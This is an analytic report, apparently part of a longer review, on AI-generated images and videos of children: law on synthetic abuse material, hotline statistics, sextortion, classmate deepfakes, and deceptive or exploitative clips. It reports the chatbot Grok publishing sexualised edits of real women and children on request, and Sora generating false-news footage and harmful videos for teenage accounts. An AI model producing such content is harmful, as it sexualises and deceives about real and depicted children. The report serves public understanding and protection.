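*United States v. Anderegg* tested how the 2003 law applies to realistic AI-generated images. Federal prosecutors in Wisconsin charged a man with producing and distributing obscene images of children, sending them to a minor under 16, and possessing at least one at home. The government concedes that it can't link the images to any actual child. In 2025 the trial judge dismissed the possession charge but not the others. On 25 August 2026 the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal.

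The appeal judges started from *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which the Supreme Court held that a state may not punish someone merely for possessing obscene material at home. Prosecutors replied that this defendant's computer and software had crossed state lines, but the films in *Stanley* almost certainly had too. Prosecutors also argued that *Stanley* protected only obscenity involving adults. The judges answered that the decision was based on the privacy of the home, regardless of what the films showed.

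The one established exception comes from *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), in which the Supreme Court allowed states to ban possession of CSAM even at home, to protect the children in it and shrink the market for abusing more of them. The Wisconsin images showed no real child, so the government needed other reasons of comparable weight. It argued that generated images aid grooming, normalise abuse, sustain the market for real material and are hard to tell from real images. The Supreme Court had rejected all of these arguments in 2002, though it had left room for a case that showed a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" to abuse. The government brought no new evidence of such a connection.

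The judges therefore did not find that the material is harmless. They admitted to "misgivings" about applying the 2002 ruling, and two of the three asked the Supreme Court for guidance in a suitable case. They suggested that training data might matter, since a model that learned from real abuse images revives the concerns in *Osborne*, but they had no record on which to decide the point.

The ruling governs federal courts in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin and covers only possession at home, so it doesn't directly contradict the Eighth Circuit's decision about receiving such images. Oddly, it means a person may keep at home an image that they can be prosecuted for making there. In *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* (November 2026), Calvert was still calling on the Supreme Court to clarify the law.

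### Countries that do not require a real child

In the United Kingdom, a prosecutor doesn't have to prove that the child exists. The law treats an image that looks like a photograph as a "pseudo-photograph", and if it gives the impression of showing a child, it counts as showing one. Possessing such an image at home is an offence. This avoids the problem of proof that troubled the American judges, but the police still have to work out whether there is a real child to rescue.

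Canada's ban covers anyone "depicted as being" under 18, and its Supreme Court confirmed in *R. v. Sharpe* (2001) that this includes imaginary people. The Canadian judges had much the same uncertain research as the American judges who ruled a year later, so the difference between the two countries comes more from how much proof each court expected of the government. The Canadian court required only a reasoned apprehension of harm, while the American majority demanded a direct connection to harm. The Canadian court also exempted expressive material that one person makes alone and keeps for private use. It had no reason to consider whether someone who types a request into a generator has made the result alone.

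The EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse also covers realistic images, but as adopted it let member states exempt material that its maker keeps for private use. The exemption applies only if there is no risk of the material spreading and no real CSAM was used to produce it. After the discovery of CSAM in LAION-5B, a user of a generator would often be unable to show that no real CSAM was used. Countries that join the Budapest Convention may opt out of its provision on realistic images, and the United States accepted that provision only as far as its constitution allows. UNICEF wants every government to make it a crime to create, procure, possess or distribute AI-generated CSAM.

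A ban on making and sharing realistic generated CSAM seems well justified on the available evidence, whether or not the material shows a real child. The case for punishing purely private possession is less certain. It depends mostly on how much generated material hampers the prosecution of people who possess CSAM of real children, and on what the model was trained on.

### A fictional child in an advertisement

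Suppose a cereal company uses AI to generate an advertisement showing a family at breakfast. The boy at the table is not real, and no investigator will try to identify him. The advertisement will not lead anyone to abuse a child. It also spares a real boy a morning of filming under studio lights, though a child actor may lose a job he wanted.

The objection about training data still applies. In 2024 Human Rights Watch gave LAION 399 links to pictures that might reveal children's private information, none of them illegal. LAION could confirm only some of them but removed every match. Models depend on pictures of children for more than portraits. When Creţu and colleagues trained image generators on data filtered to remove children, the models had more trouble producing playgrounds and young mothers. Permission to publish a photograph doesn't cover training a model on it either. But each picture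 contributes so little to the generated boy that it would be a stretch to say the advertisement wrongs the children in the training data. Their complaint is against whoever collected the pictures, though the company should ask its supplier where they came from.

A generated boy's resemblance to a real child matters more in a national advertising campaign than in most footage, because millions of people may see him and one of them may be the real child's mother. The company should withdraw the advertisement if a family makes a credible complaint. On an ordinary shoot, a parent or chaperone can also object to a costume or pose that sexualises a child without being explicit. Nobody has that role when the child is generated, so the company would also need to replace this safeguard.

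The school is in an easier position because its staff know every pupil and could make sure the generated girl doesn't look like any of them. They would still have to decide what to tell visitors who ask which class she is in.

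## Sexual abuse material and sexualised deepfakes

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, found 13 AI-generated child sexual abuse videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025, according to its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos*. The IWF applies UK law, so its totals can include videos of both identifiable and fictional children.

### The move from stills to video

The IWF receives reports from the public, technology companies, the police and other hotlines, and its staff also search the web. Analysts decide whether each item breaks British law and grade it A, B or C, with A the most severe. They put 65% of the AI-generated videos in category A, compared with 43% of the other criminal videos they saw in 2025.

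The gap is large, but it isn't stable. The Japan Times reported that 78% of the videos in the first half of 2025 were category A (1,006 of 1,286). IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) counts 2,233 category A videos for the whole year. That leaves 57% for the second half (1,227 of 2,157), assuming IWF didn't revise its half-year count. The comparison for still images is mixed. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* puts 23% of AI stills in category A, against 15% of other stills, but it also puts more of them in category C, the least severe (64% against 50%). The claim that AI makes abuse material more extreme is therefore better supported for video than for still images.

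The IWF found 8,029 realistic AI-generated stills and videos in 2025, up 14% from 2024, according to its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). The total rose much less than the number of videos because the number of stills fell by about a third. A 14% rise implies a 2024 total of about 7,040, of which only 13 were videos and about 7,030 were stills. In 2025 there were 4,586 stills, and video had grown from 0.2% of the total to 43%. Because the 14% is rounded, the 2024 total could be off by about 30 either way, but that would hardly change the result.

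The apparent growth depends heavily on what is counted. The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) used the number of reports, and one report can contain many images.

| What the IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports containing realistic AI-generated CSAM | 193 | 491 | up 154% |
| Images and videos together | about 7,040 (derived) | 8,029 | up 14% |
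| Still images | about 7,030 (derived) | 4,586 | down about 35% |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | up about 265-fold |

Figures for 2026 suggest that offenders were making AI-generated video in addition to stills, not in place of them. The IWF found 6,310 AI-generated stills in the first six months of the year, 40% more than in all of 2025, according to *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026). The 2025 figure in that comparison, 4,512, is slightly lower than the one the IWF published earlier. The new count covers only stills, as *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (InternetUA, 2026) notes, so it can't show whether video kept growing.

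Better software is the most likely cause of the jump in video. IWF (2026) reports that developers released several open video models in 2025 and that offenders began using them immediately. More intensive searching by analysts or the discovery of one large collection could easily produce a 14% rise, but these could hardly produce a 265-fold rise by themselves. The exact multiple is unimportant, however, because the count started from only 13 videos.

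The IWF warns against treating its figures as a measure of global prevalence. The figures cover only what analysts found, and analysts mostly cannot access private collections. One child can also appear in hundreds of images, so the number of items does not show how many victims there are.

Analysts can no longer rely on generated images looking too polished. The IWF says its analysts often recognise material as synthetic only because they know the victim and know that the scene never took place. If nobody at the charity recognises the child, convincing AI footage may therefore be counted as abuse material made without AI. In the 2025 figures, AI accounted for 1% of the criminal images and about 5% of the criminal videos, and both shares are probably too low.

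### What children report

Surveys can reach children whose pictures hotlines never see. The figure of 1.2 million children in 11 countries is an estimate that UNICEF, working with ECPAT and Interpol, scaled up from household surveys designed to represent each country. Interviewers spoke to one child aged 12 to 17 in each household and to a parent or caregiver, with samples of about 1,000 internet-using children. The question covered the past year.

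In some of the countries, one child in 25 reported that somebody had turned their pictures into sexually explicit deepfakes. In a sample of 1,000, that would be 40 children, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 5% because of sampling error alone.

The estimate is probably too low. A child can't report a deepfake she has never heard of, and some who know about one won't mention it to a stranger in their own home. The survey also left out everyone under 12. The estimate could instead be too high, for instance if children reported pictures that were only rumoured to exist. Much depends on how interviewers explain the question. In a June 2024 survey of families by the British online-safety charity Internet Matters (2024), 61% of children said they didn't know or understand the word "deepfake".

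Under-18s in Britain can report sexual images of themselves and have them blocked through Report Remove, which the IWF runs with the counselling service Childline. In 2025 it received 1,894 reports, and in 397 of them the child believed that at least some of the imagery was fake. There were already 420 such reports in the first half of 2026, according to IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026). Analysts confirmed that the imagery was illegal in 268 of those cases, compared with 221 in all of 2025.

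An advantage of these numbers is that each report comes from a real child. But the child judges whether the picture is fake, and "fake" includes ordinary photo editing as well as AI. The form has offered the "fake" option only since 2025, so some of the increase may come from children learning that they can use it.

### The American hotline's 400,000 reports

By far the largest official figures come from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the US hotline for child sexual exploitation. US companies must send NCMEC a report when they find suspected CSAM on their services. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* lists 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and more than 400,000 in 2025.

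Until recently the figure for 2025 was 1.5 million reports. About 1.1 million came from Amazon, which had scanned images and videos from the public web before using them to train its models. These reports concerned possible abuse images that were already online, not the generation of new ones, but many people took them for reports of AI-generated material. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, described how press coverage of an earlier batch of 380,000 Amazon reports left readers to guess what the number meant.

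After staff reviewed the reports, Amazon concluded that 99.6% were false positives. It confirmed 4,376 and retracted the other 1,093,671. Amazon's overcautious filter had therefore produced more than two thirds of what looked like a national statistic on AI and child abuse.

The remaining 400,000 reports still mix very different things:

- More than 200,000 mention some link to AI but don't contain enough information to say what it was. In NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026), published in March, this group numbered 133,000.
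- More than 145,000 concern users who put an existing abuse file through an AI tool, without a written instruction.
- More than 30,000 concern attempts to generate CSAM from an uploaded file and a written instruction.
- More than 12,000 concern CSAM that companies found in training data.
- More than 7,000 concern users who generated or possessed AI-made CSAM.
- More than 3,000 concern other uses, such as exploitation by chat.

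The 7,000 figure, less than 2% of the headline figure, is the starting point for estimating how many people US companies caught with AI-generated CSAM. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* uses a wider figure of 182,000, which adds the attempts and the altered files. This is a fair measure of what offenders try to do with AI, though some of those attempts presumably failed. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) points out that all these figures are counts of tips, not of children or images.

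Between January 2023 and December 2025, staff at NCMEC's hotline labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated. The companies that submitted files had marked just over 11,000 that way, although the reporting form has had a box for it since October 2023. Police who relied on the companies' labels would miss most of the generated material.

### Harm to the child

A sexual deepfake can humiliate a child even if everyone who sees it knows it is fake, because she knows her classmates have seen her that way. UNICEF USA's *UNICEF Urges Action to Protect Children from AI-Generated Sexual Content* (2026) lists consequences including shame, stigma, isolation, lasting emotional harm, and moral judgement from adults and other children. The NSPCC, which runs Childline, says children who call about such images are often frightened, ashamed and unsure where to turn.

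Teenagers in the Internet Matters research rated abuse through nude deepfakes as worse than sexual abuse with real images. Most of them were presumably imagining the experience, so their answers are weak evidence about which does more damage, but their reasons deserve attention. They mentioned having no control over the image, not knowing about it or who had made it, and fearing that people would think it was real. A girl who sent a boyfriend a photograph knows what it shows and who had it first, whereas a girl shown in a deepfake may know neither and may also have to persuade her parents that it isn't real.

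Deepfakes have also made extortion easier. In a typical sextortion scheme, an offender poses as an attractive stranger, persuades a teenager to send a nude picture, and then threatens to send it to family and friends unless the teenager pays. NCMEC has seen cases where the child refused and the offender generated an explicit image instead. A child who follows the standard advice never to send nude pictures can therefore still be blackmailed.

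The IWF handled 397 sextortion cases involving children in 2025, more than twice as many as the year before, and 98% of the victims were boys aged 14 to 17. (A separate count, of reports to Report Remove in which a child believed the imagery was fake, is also 397.) Sextortion reports in the first half of 2026 exceeded the total for 2025, according to the IWF's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s*. In the United States, NCMEC received an average of 137 reports of financial sextortion a day in 2025, and it knows of at least three dozen teenage boys who have killed themselves after becoming victims. These figures cover extortion with real pictures as well as generated ones, so they show how dangerous sextortion is but not how often it involves AI.

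Girls and boys face different risks. Girls appeared in 97% of the AI-generated abuse images that the IWF assessed in 2025, compared with 77% of the other abuse images. Nearly all the extortion victims were boys.

Offenders can use AI to make new abuse videos of a survivor even after she has become an adult and the person who first photographed her has gone to prison. IWF analysts regularly see new videos of children they recognise from old abuse images, sometimes in scenes worse than the abuse they suffered. Some offenders share models adapted to reproduce a particular victim so that others can make more material. Survivors have no way to know how many people are doing this. The IWF also warns that defendants can claim that a genuine recording of abuse is AI-generated.

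Sexual images of a child are very hard to remove from circulation. NCMEC has tracked the images of one child for 20 years and seen them more than 1.4 million times in the files it receives. Those images record real abuse, but offenders can copy a generated image just as easily. Children can ask for help through Report Remove in Britain or NCMEC's Take It Down internationally. Both services give participating companies the image's fingerprint so they can find and block copies. In 2025, platforms took an average of 2.6 days to remove material after NCMEC notified them.

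Fingerprints work less well against generated material because each new clip has a different fingerprint. If a platform blocks a sexual deepfake made from a girl's school portrait, the person who made it can make another from the same portrait.

### Deepfakes made by schoolmates

Victims often know the person responsible. NCMEC identified more than 275 children as direct victims of AI-generated CSAM in 2024 and 2025, and in many of those cases the offender was someone in the child's life with direct access to them. It also tracks cases across the United States in which pupils use nudification apps on one another. Classmates already have photographs of each other on their phones, such as team pictures and birthday selfies. Some nudification services can now turn one such picture into a sexual video as well as a still, according to the IWF.

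The Star's *Too many kids already know someone who's been deepfaked* (2026) reports that as many as one American child in eight personally knows someone who has been the target of a deepfake, and one in four has seen a sexualised deepfake of someone they recognise. These figures are second-hand, from a newspaper column that calls them estimates. The share of children who are targets themselves could be far smaller than one in eight, because many children can know the same victim. If a boy makes one deepfake of one girl in a school of 800 and other pupils hear about it, several hundred can truthfully say that they know a victim. The one in four also includes children who have only seen a deepfake of a celebrity.

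In a survey of British children by the charity Internet Matters, a quarter of vulnerable children reported some experience with a nude deepfake, compared with 11% of other children. Teenage boys were twice as likely to report it as teenage girls. "Experience" is a broad term, and the charity also describes these children as having "engaged with" a deepfake. Girls are the usual targets, so the result for boys would make sense if many of them had come across the images or made them. The UNICEF survey's question was narrower, which makes it the better guide to how many children become victims, although it doesn't distinguish deepfakes made by schoolmates from those made by strangers.

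A sexualised deepfake made by a classmate may be seen by only thirty people and still harm a girl more than one on an obscure website, because those thirty people are most of her social world. She may sit next to the boy who made it, and he may think it a prank. Punishing him doesn't settle how she can go back to lessons with the others who saw it, which is one reason a school's own duties matter.

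### Grok, December 2025 to January 2026

Pupils have to seek out nudification apps, but at the end of 2025 users of the social network X found that the chatbot Grok would do much the same thing in public. Grok is made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owned X. Users could post a photograph and ask Grok's X account to alter it, and Grok would publish the result as a reply. In late December, large numbers of users began asking it to undress women and children in real photographs or put them in bikinis. Interest grew sharply on 31 December, after Musk shared a generated picture of himself in a bikini.

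*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the following nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. The New York Times journalists ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to find pictures of women and the other to classify whether they were sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated conservatively that 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women, but this estimate does not cover children.

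The estimate for children comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit that drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok produced over 11 days. With the help of AI, it judged that 12,995 of them sexualised an adult or a child, and that 101 of these were likely to show children. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* puts the resulting estimates for the whole period at about 3 million sexualised images, including 23,338 of children. By these estimates, children account for less than 1% of the sexualised images.

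The estimate for children rests on only 101 images, so chance alone could put the real number anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. The definition matters more, because CCDH counted an image as sexualised if it showed a person in a sexual position or in revealing clothing, including swimwear and underwear. An image can meet that definition without legally being CSAM. The sample also covered Grok's images in general, so some of the children may be fictional. The IWF counts only what its analysts have judged illegal, so CCDH's estimate of 23,338 images in 11 days and the IWF's 8,029 items in a year don't show that Grok produced three times as much CSAM as the whole internet.

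Musk's critics and supporters may also disagree about how far to trust CCDH, which his company sued in 2023 over earlier research on X. A court dismissed the case, and the appeal was pending in January. But CCDH's finding that sexualised images were very common has independent support. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the week to 1 January and found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the images, Computer Weekly reported. The New York Times count provides no support for CCDH's figure of 23,000, because it measured only images of women.

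On 3 January X promised to remove illegal material and suspend users who asked for it, but announced no change to Grok itself, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026). Around 8 January it limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, and the number of images dropped considerably. By then, regulators in several countries were investigating. On 14 January X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, including for paying users. It also began blocking users from generating such images where they are illegal, DW reported.

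Grok is a closed service, so xAI could have refused these requests from the first day. The drop after 8 January shows how much difference even a crude restriction made. Conger and colleagues reported that the January changes applied to Grok on X but not to its separate app and website. The changes also did not address images that were already public. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X, according to Holyrood.

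## Non-sexual footage put to deceptive or exploitative use

Nothing in the school's welcome clip would break a platform's rules, but a stranger could repost it unchanged with a caption saying that the girl has been missing since Tuesday. Thousands of people might share it and a few might send money. Another stranger might post the same clip on an account that collects videos of little girls for an audience of adults.

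The false caption is deceptive because it leads viewers to take a false scene as real. This wrongs the people who believe it and anyone they go on to blame. The second stranger's post is exploitative because it uses a child's image to benefit someone else in a way that harms the child. Labelling the clip as AI-generated wouldn't prevent exploitation, which doesn't require anyone to be fooled.

### Invented children in appeals and false news

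In October 2023, during the first days of the war in Gaza, an AI-generated picture of a baby crying in rubble spread widely as a scene from the bombing. Fact-checkers found that it had already circulated that February, after the earthquake in Turkey and Syria. Fraudsters claiming to collect money for victims of the same earthquake used a generated picture of a rescuer holding a child. The BBC reported that the rescuer had six fingers on one hand. A Greek fire officer had apparently made the picture as a tribute to rescue workers.

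Exposing a fake doesn't always change minds. After Hurricane Helene in 2024, Americans shared a generated picture of a crying girl in a boat with a puppy, and some used it to accuse the government of neglect. A Republican Party official who had posted it replied that she didn't know where it came from and that it didn't matter. She felt it stood for something true. Real children had lost their homes in the storm, and the fake made genuine pictures of them easier to dismiss.

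Those were all still images. NewsGuard's *OpenAI’s Sora* tested how easily a video generator could illustrate false news. The company, which rates the reliability of news sources, took 20 false claims that had spread in September and October 2025 and tried each up to three times. Sora produced a video for 16 of them, 11 on the first attempt. One video showed a toddler supposedly detained by American immigration officers, and NewsGuard judged it more realistic than the blurry image that had originally accompanied the claim. The toddler was fictional, so rules protecting real people's likenesses would not have stopped the video. Twenty claims are too few to give a precise failure rate, and NewsGuard left out claims about named officials, which Sora's rules covered separately.

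Some AI-generated children are used to seek sympathy instead of money. Lead Stories' *Don't Let Fake Father-Daughter Hospital Scenes Put Your Judgment In A Coma* (2026) describes viral videos in which a father cries beside his unconscious daughter's hospital bed and asks viewers to pray for her. The American fact-checkers found that many of the videos were AI-generated. Viewers lose very little by praying for a girl who doesn't exist, which raises the question of why people make these clips.

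People probably post generated videos of sick children because they can make money from the attention. The Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita identified 550 TikTok accounts that posted generated footage of protests (*TikTok polarization industry*, 2026). Their owners wanted to gain followers quickly, then sell the accounts or earn money through TikTok's rewards programme. Those clips weren't about children, but a sick child attracts the same kind of attention as a crying protester. Families with a child who really is in intensive care probably have the most to lose, because they have to ask for help from an audience that others have already fooled.

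### False proof of a kidnapping

The FBI's *Criminals Using Altered Proof-of-Life Media to Extort Victims in Virtual Kidnapping* (2025) warns of a fraud in which criminals text someone to say they have kidnapped a relative. They threaten violence and send what looks like a genuine photo or video of the relative, sometimes in a message that soon disappears. The warning describes altered photos without mentioning AI, but Axios' *AI-generated kidnapping scams are coming, FBI warns* (2025) makes the connection explicit. A close look at the picture often reveals a missing scar or tattoo, or wrong body proportions. These checks work better for adults, since young children are unlikely to have tattoos.

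A family in Indore, India, seems to have been targeted with a version of this fraud on a video call. Their son, a Class 10 pupil, left for a coaching class on 2 February 2026 and didn't come home. His parents reported him missing and posted his photograph and a phone number on social media. The next day, a caller with a partly hidden face showed them a captive boy who looked like their son and threatened to kill him. They paid 102,000 rupees, a little over $1,000, according to Free Press Journal's *‘Deep Fake’ Tech Used To Extort ₹1 lakh City Family* (2026). The fraud came to light on 4 February, when the boy contacted a friend.

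Police suspected that the callers used a deepfake but had not confirmed it. A boy of similar build on a poor connection might have been enough to convince the family. Free Press Journal's *Indore DeepFake Scam* (2026) reports that the callers rang soon after the photograph went online, so the family's own appeal probably gave them the opportunity.

The FBI's most useful advice is to try to reach the relative before paying. This quickly exposes the fraud if the child is safe and reachable, but it doesn't help parents whose child really is missing. The FBI also warns families who post about a missing person to expect false information from scammers. These parents could hardly have avoided posting, since publicity is one of the few ways to find a missing child. They could have tested the caller by asking for a code word, which the FBI suggests families agree on in advance.

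The OECD's *Indian Teen Uses AI-Generated Images to Fake Kidnapping for Ransom* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes a pupil in Uttar Pradesh who staged his own kidnapping to pay off online gaming debts. He deceived his father with AI-generated stills that showed him injured, and police mobilised before finding him safe. Nobody exploited the boy's image, since he chose how to use it. He wronged his father, who believed his son was hurt, and anyone else who needed the police that day.

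### A dead child made to speak

James Bulger was two years old when two older boys murdered him near Liverpool in 1993. Videos on TikTok have shown a likeness of him narrating his own story. His family did not agree to any of them, and his mother, Denise Fergus, publicly called for a law against such clips.

Almost all viewers knew that the boy had died and that a toddler couldn't have recorded the narration, so the clips are better described as exploitation than deception. Whoever posts one gains an audience from the boy's death, and the harm falls on his parents and brothers, since he can no longer be hurt.

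### Pupils accused of things they didn't do

On 24 September 2026 an X user posted a video about two boys who had beaten a nine-year-old girl on a Florida school bus. The video gave names for the girl and one of the boys, showed a photograph of each, and said that the boy had received only a stern warning. The user presented the case as evidence that courts treat Black teenagers too leniently.

Lead Stories' *Video Claiming Florida School Bus Beating Of 'Lily Trejo' By 'Jake Lynch'* (2026) traced the phone footage of a real attack to a local television report from February 2023. An automated detector rated the narration and large parts of the video as probably AI-generated. The two photographs showed other children, from unrelated cases. Prosecutors had in fact charged the 15-year-old attacker with battery, and told the fact-checkers that juvenile records were not public.

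The clearest victim is the boy in the photograph, whom deceived viewers would take for the attacker. Florida has good reasons to keep juvenile records closed, but this also made the false names hard to disprove, because officials couldn't say who the real children were. The fact-check appeared five days after the post.

Most clips that target pupils never reach a fact-checker. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil-liberties group, surveyed students and teachers about deepfake pictures, video and sound recordings of people connected with their school, including staff (CDT, 2024). It found that 40% of 1,316 students and 29% of 1,006 teachers had heard of at least one in the 2023–24 school year. Only 15% of students had heard of a sexual deepfake, according to Marketplace's *Illicit sexually explicit deepfakes are becoming a problem in schools* (2024). At least a quarter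 of students had therefore heard only of deepfakes that weren't sexual, assuming they answered the two questions consistently. These figures measure awareness, not how many pupils were targets.

Schools have begun adding deepfakes to their rules on bullying. Illinois now requires this, and a principal there expects the change to end arguments about whether the rules apply, according to Banerji (2026), in *Deepfakes Are Supercharging Cyberbullying. How Should Schools Respond?*. Kristin Woelfel, a lawyer at CDT, told Banerji that a policy should also say whom to report a deepfake to, because an adult's first reaction can affect how well the pupil recovers. Staff may not be ready to handle such reports, since survey data published in November show that many educators know little about the risks, according to Banerji (2026), in *Fake AI Images Are Targeting Students and Teachers. Schools Aren't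 Prepared*.

The first reaction matters even more when the clip shows a pupil breaking the rules. If a boy reports a video in which he appears to shout abuse at a teacher, the person he tells may also decide his punishment. Before it disciplines anyone, a school should find out where he was at the time and who posted the clip first, without assuming that the clip is either real or fake.

A Pennsylvania case shows how badly that assumption can go wrong. In 2021 prosecutors accused a mother of making deepfakes of her daughter's rivals on a cheerleading squad, including a video of a girl vaping, and the story made international news. Experts who analysed the vaping video found no sign of alteration, and prosecutors conceded that they couldn't confirm it was fake, according to Gizmodo's *Deepfake cheer mom sues for defamation*. The daughter said in an interview that people had attacked her mother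 across social media and that her mother no longer worked.

A jury still convicted the mother of harassment in March 2022 because she had repeatedly messaged the girls' parents (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *A Bucks cheerleading mom was found guilty of harassing her daughter's rivals*, 2022). Authentic footage can also be used to bully, so a school that stops investigating once it knows whether AI was involved may miss the bullying.

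One Illinois principal whom Banerji interviewed arranges for a suspended pupil and the pupil he hurt to talk before they share a classroom again. This seems well suited to cases where the video was a cruel joke, provided the target wants to meet.

### Exploitation without explicit footage

The best-documented case of exploitation comes from Maldita, whose staff use test accounts to look for disinformation on TikTok. One of them noticed a series of non-explicit AI-generated videos of young girls in sexualised clothing or poses. The organisation found more than 20 accounts that had posted over 5,200 such videos and had about 550,000 followers combined, according to Desmarais (2025), in *Thousands of AI videos featuring sexualised minors shared on TikTok, report finds*. Most of the videos were not marked as AI-generated, although TikTok requires a label. Some accounts charged subscribers a monthly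 fee, of which TikTok kept roughly half.

Comments under many of the videos linked to another service's private groups, which offered CSAM for sale. Maldita bought nothing and reported the groups to the Spanish police.

*Videos of sexually suggestive, AI-generated children are racking up millions of likes*, by CNN's Duffy, describes how the researchers then tested TikTok's response. On 2 December 2025 they used the app's reporting tool to flag 15 of the accounts and 60 videos. Three days later TikTok replied that 14 of the accounts broke no rule and that it had restricted the other. The researchers appealed these decisions, and TikTok confirmed each one exactly 30 minutes later, which suggests that nobody looked again. TikTok acted on 14 of the 60 videos at first and on four more after appeals, so 42 stayed up. Thirteen of the accounts were still active the following week.

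TikTok says it proactively removes 97% of content that violates its AI rules. Platforms generally calculate such rates from the material they have removed, counting how much of it they found before a user complained, so videos that moderators wrongly clear are left out. TikTok's figure may therefore be compatible with Maldita's result. Maldita's sample can't give an overall rate either, because the researchers chose accounts they already considered to be violations.

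As far as anyone knows, the girls in these videos are fictional, which makes it harder to say who is exploited. One group is the children in the material for sale. The accounts gathered people with a sexual interest in children and put them one link away from sellers, whose material may well show real abuse.

Videos of real girls attract the same audience. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Maldita.es, 2026) counted 1,383 potential offenders in the comments on 50 TikTok videos of young girls, offering to trade, give away or sell CSAM. That is nearly 28 per video, though the 50 are unlikely to be typical. The harm comes from some of the people watching, not from a girl who films herself dancing in her bedroom or from the video she makes.

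WIRED reported in December 2025 on a different genre, mock toy advertisements made with Sora 2 in which fictional children present products with a sexual double meaning. Its journalists worked from clips they found on social media, so the article does not establish how common the genre was. OpenAI told the magazine that it had banned several accounts.

For *OpenAI's Sora 2 exposes teens to violent, racist, and harmful content* (2025), researchers at the campaign group Ekō opened Sora accounts registered to teenagers and used them to generate 22 videos that they judged harmful, including scenes of drug use, references to self-harm and role-play of school shootings. Futurism published details from the report, in which Ekō argues that all of this content broke OpenAI's own policies. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* had promised to filter harmful material out of teenagers' feeds, yet the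 app recommended racist, antisemitic and violent clips to the test accounts within minutes.

Ekō obtained 22 clips, which shows that the safeguards could fail but not how often they did. Ekō was also campaigning against OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit structure at the time, and it acknowledges that the company had tightened moderation soon after launch. However, Common Sense Media, which assesses products for families, was also critical and rated Sora 2 an "Unacceptable Risk" for teenagers.

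Ekō's clips don't fit neatly under either deception or exploitation, because the most likely victims are the teenagers who watch them. But one finding concerns the children depicted: some videos showed Black boys as armed or aggressive when the request hadn't mentioned race. Nobody could identify those boys, but such footage may affect how viewers treat real Black boys.

### What moderators should judge

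Platforms have to turn all this into rules that thousands of moderators and their software can apply in seconds. They can base those rules on the clip alone, on its caption and audience, or on everything the account has posted, but each approach gets some cases wrong.

| Footage | If moderators judge only the clip | If they judge caption and audience | If they judge the account's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
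| Invented disaster victim in a false appeal | They miss it | They catch it if they check the claim | They catch repeat posters |
| Sexualised but non-explicit clips, posted in bulk | They miss the milder clips | They catch it from the comments | They catch it |
| A girl's own dance video with predatory comments | They rightly leave it up | They may wrongly remove it | They rightly leave it up |
| A single clip that makes a pupil appear to misbehave | They miss it | They catch it if they believe the pupil | They miss it |
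| A drama about violence in a school | They may wrongly remove it | They leave it up | They leave it up |

Judging a clip on its own is quick and consistent. This is the right approach for CSAM, because no caption makes it acceptable, but it fails for most of the footage in this section. A moderator who sees one generated clip of a girl eating ice cream has no reason to act, but does have a reason if there are four hundred similar clips with a subscription button and comments about her body.

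TikTok's guidelines already prohibit accounts "focused on AI images of youth" in adult clothing or sexualised poses. This rule appears to fit most of the 15 accounts Maldita reported, but TikTok's reviewers applied it to at most one of them. A better rule would have made little difference unless TikTok also gave its reviewers time to open an account and scroll through it.

An account rule could also catch innocent accounts. Children's clothing shops and gymnastics clubs post hundreds of videos of children, and some attract vile comments through no fault of their own. The accounts that Maldita found are different because they both post sexualised footage and have owners who profit from the audience. Account rules also do nothing about a boy who posts one cruel clip of a classmate from an account that otherwise shows football.

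Captions are the best evidence of deception, because generated footage of a child in a flood is deceptive only if someone claims that the flood happened. But checking the claim takes time, and captions don't stay attached when footage is reposted. Good Morning America reported that users could easily share Sora videos on other platforms, where children of any age might see them. Someone can repost a clip as news even if its maker described it as fiction. Moderators should therefore judge each post by how its poster presents the footage, and leave the original up if it was presented honestly.

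An account's audience is useful evidence about the account, but a poor reason to remove a child's own video. Removing videos over predatory comments would mean that a girl who posted a video of herself dancing in her bedroom could lose it because of what grown men wrote under it. Anyone who disliked her could get the video removed by writing such comments. The platform should ban the commenters and report them to the authorities. Meanwhile, it can close the comments or stop recommending the video to strangers.

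No version of these rules would have helped the parents in Indore, who received the false proof on a private call.

### Satire, drama and education

Some of the scenes that Ekō obtained could appear in a serious film. A drama about a school shooting has to show frightened pupils, and using generated children would spare young actors from rehearsing it. A history teacher might make a clip of a child working in a Victorian cotton mill, which no camera recorded. If the class knows that AI made the clip, nobody is deceived, and no living child is harmed. The teacher should still check details such as the machinery, because pupils may remember a mistake in a video for longer than one in a textbook.

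In 2023, Deutsche Telekom centred a public warning on a deepfake of a child. The film used AI to show a nine-year-old girl, played by an actor, as an adult telling her parents what strangers could do with the pictures they post. A ban on deepfakes of children would have blocked this film, which is one of the better-known warnings about them. The film worked because the family had agreed to take part and the audience learned how it was made.

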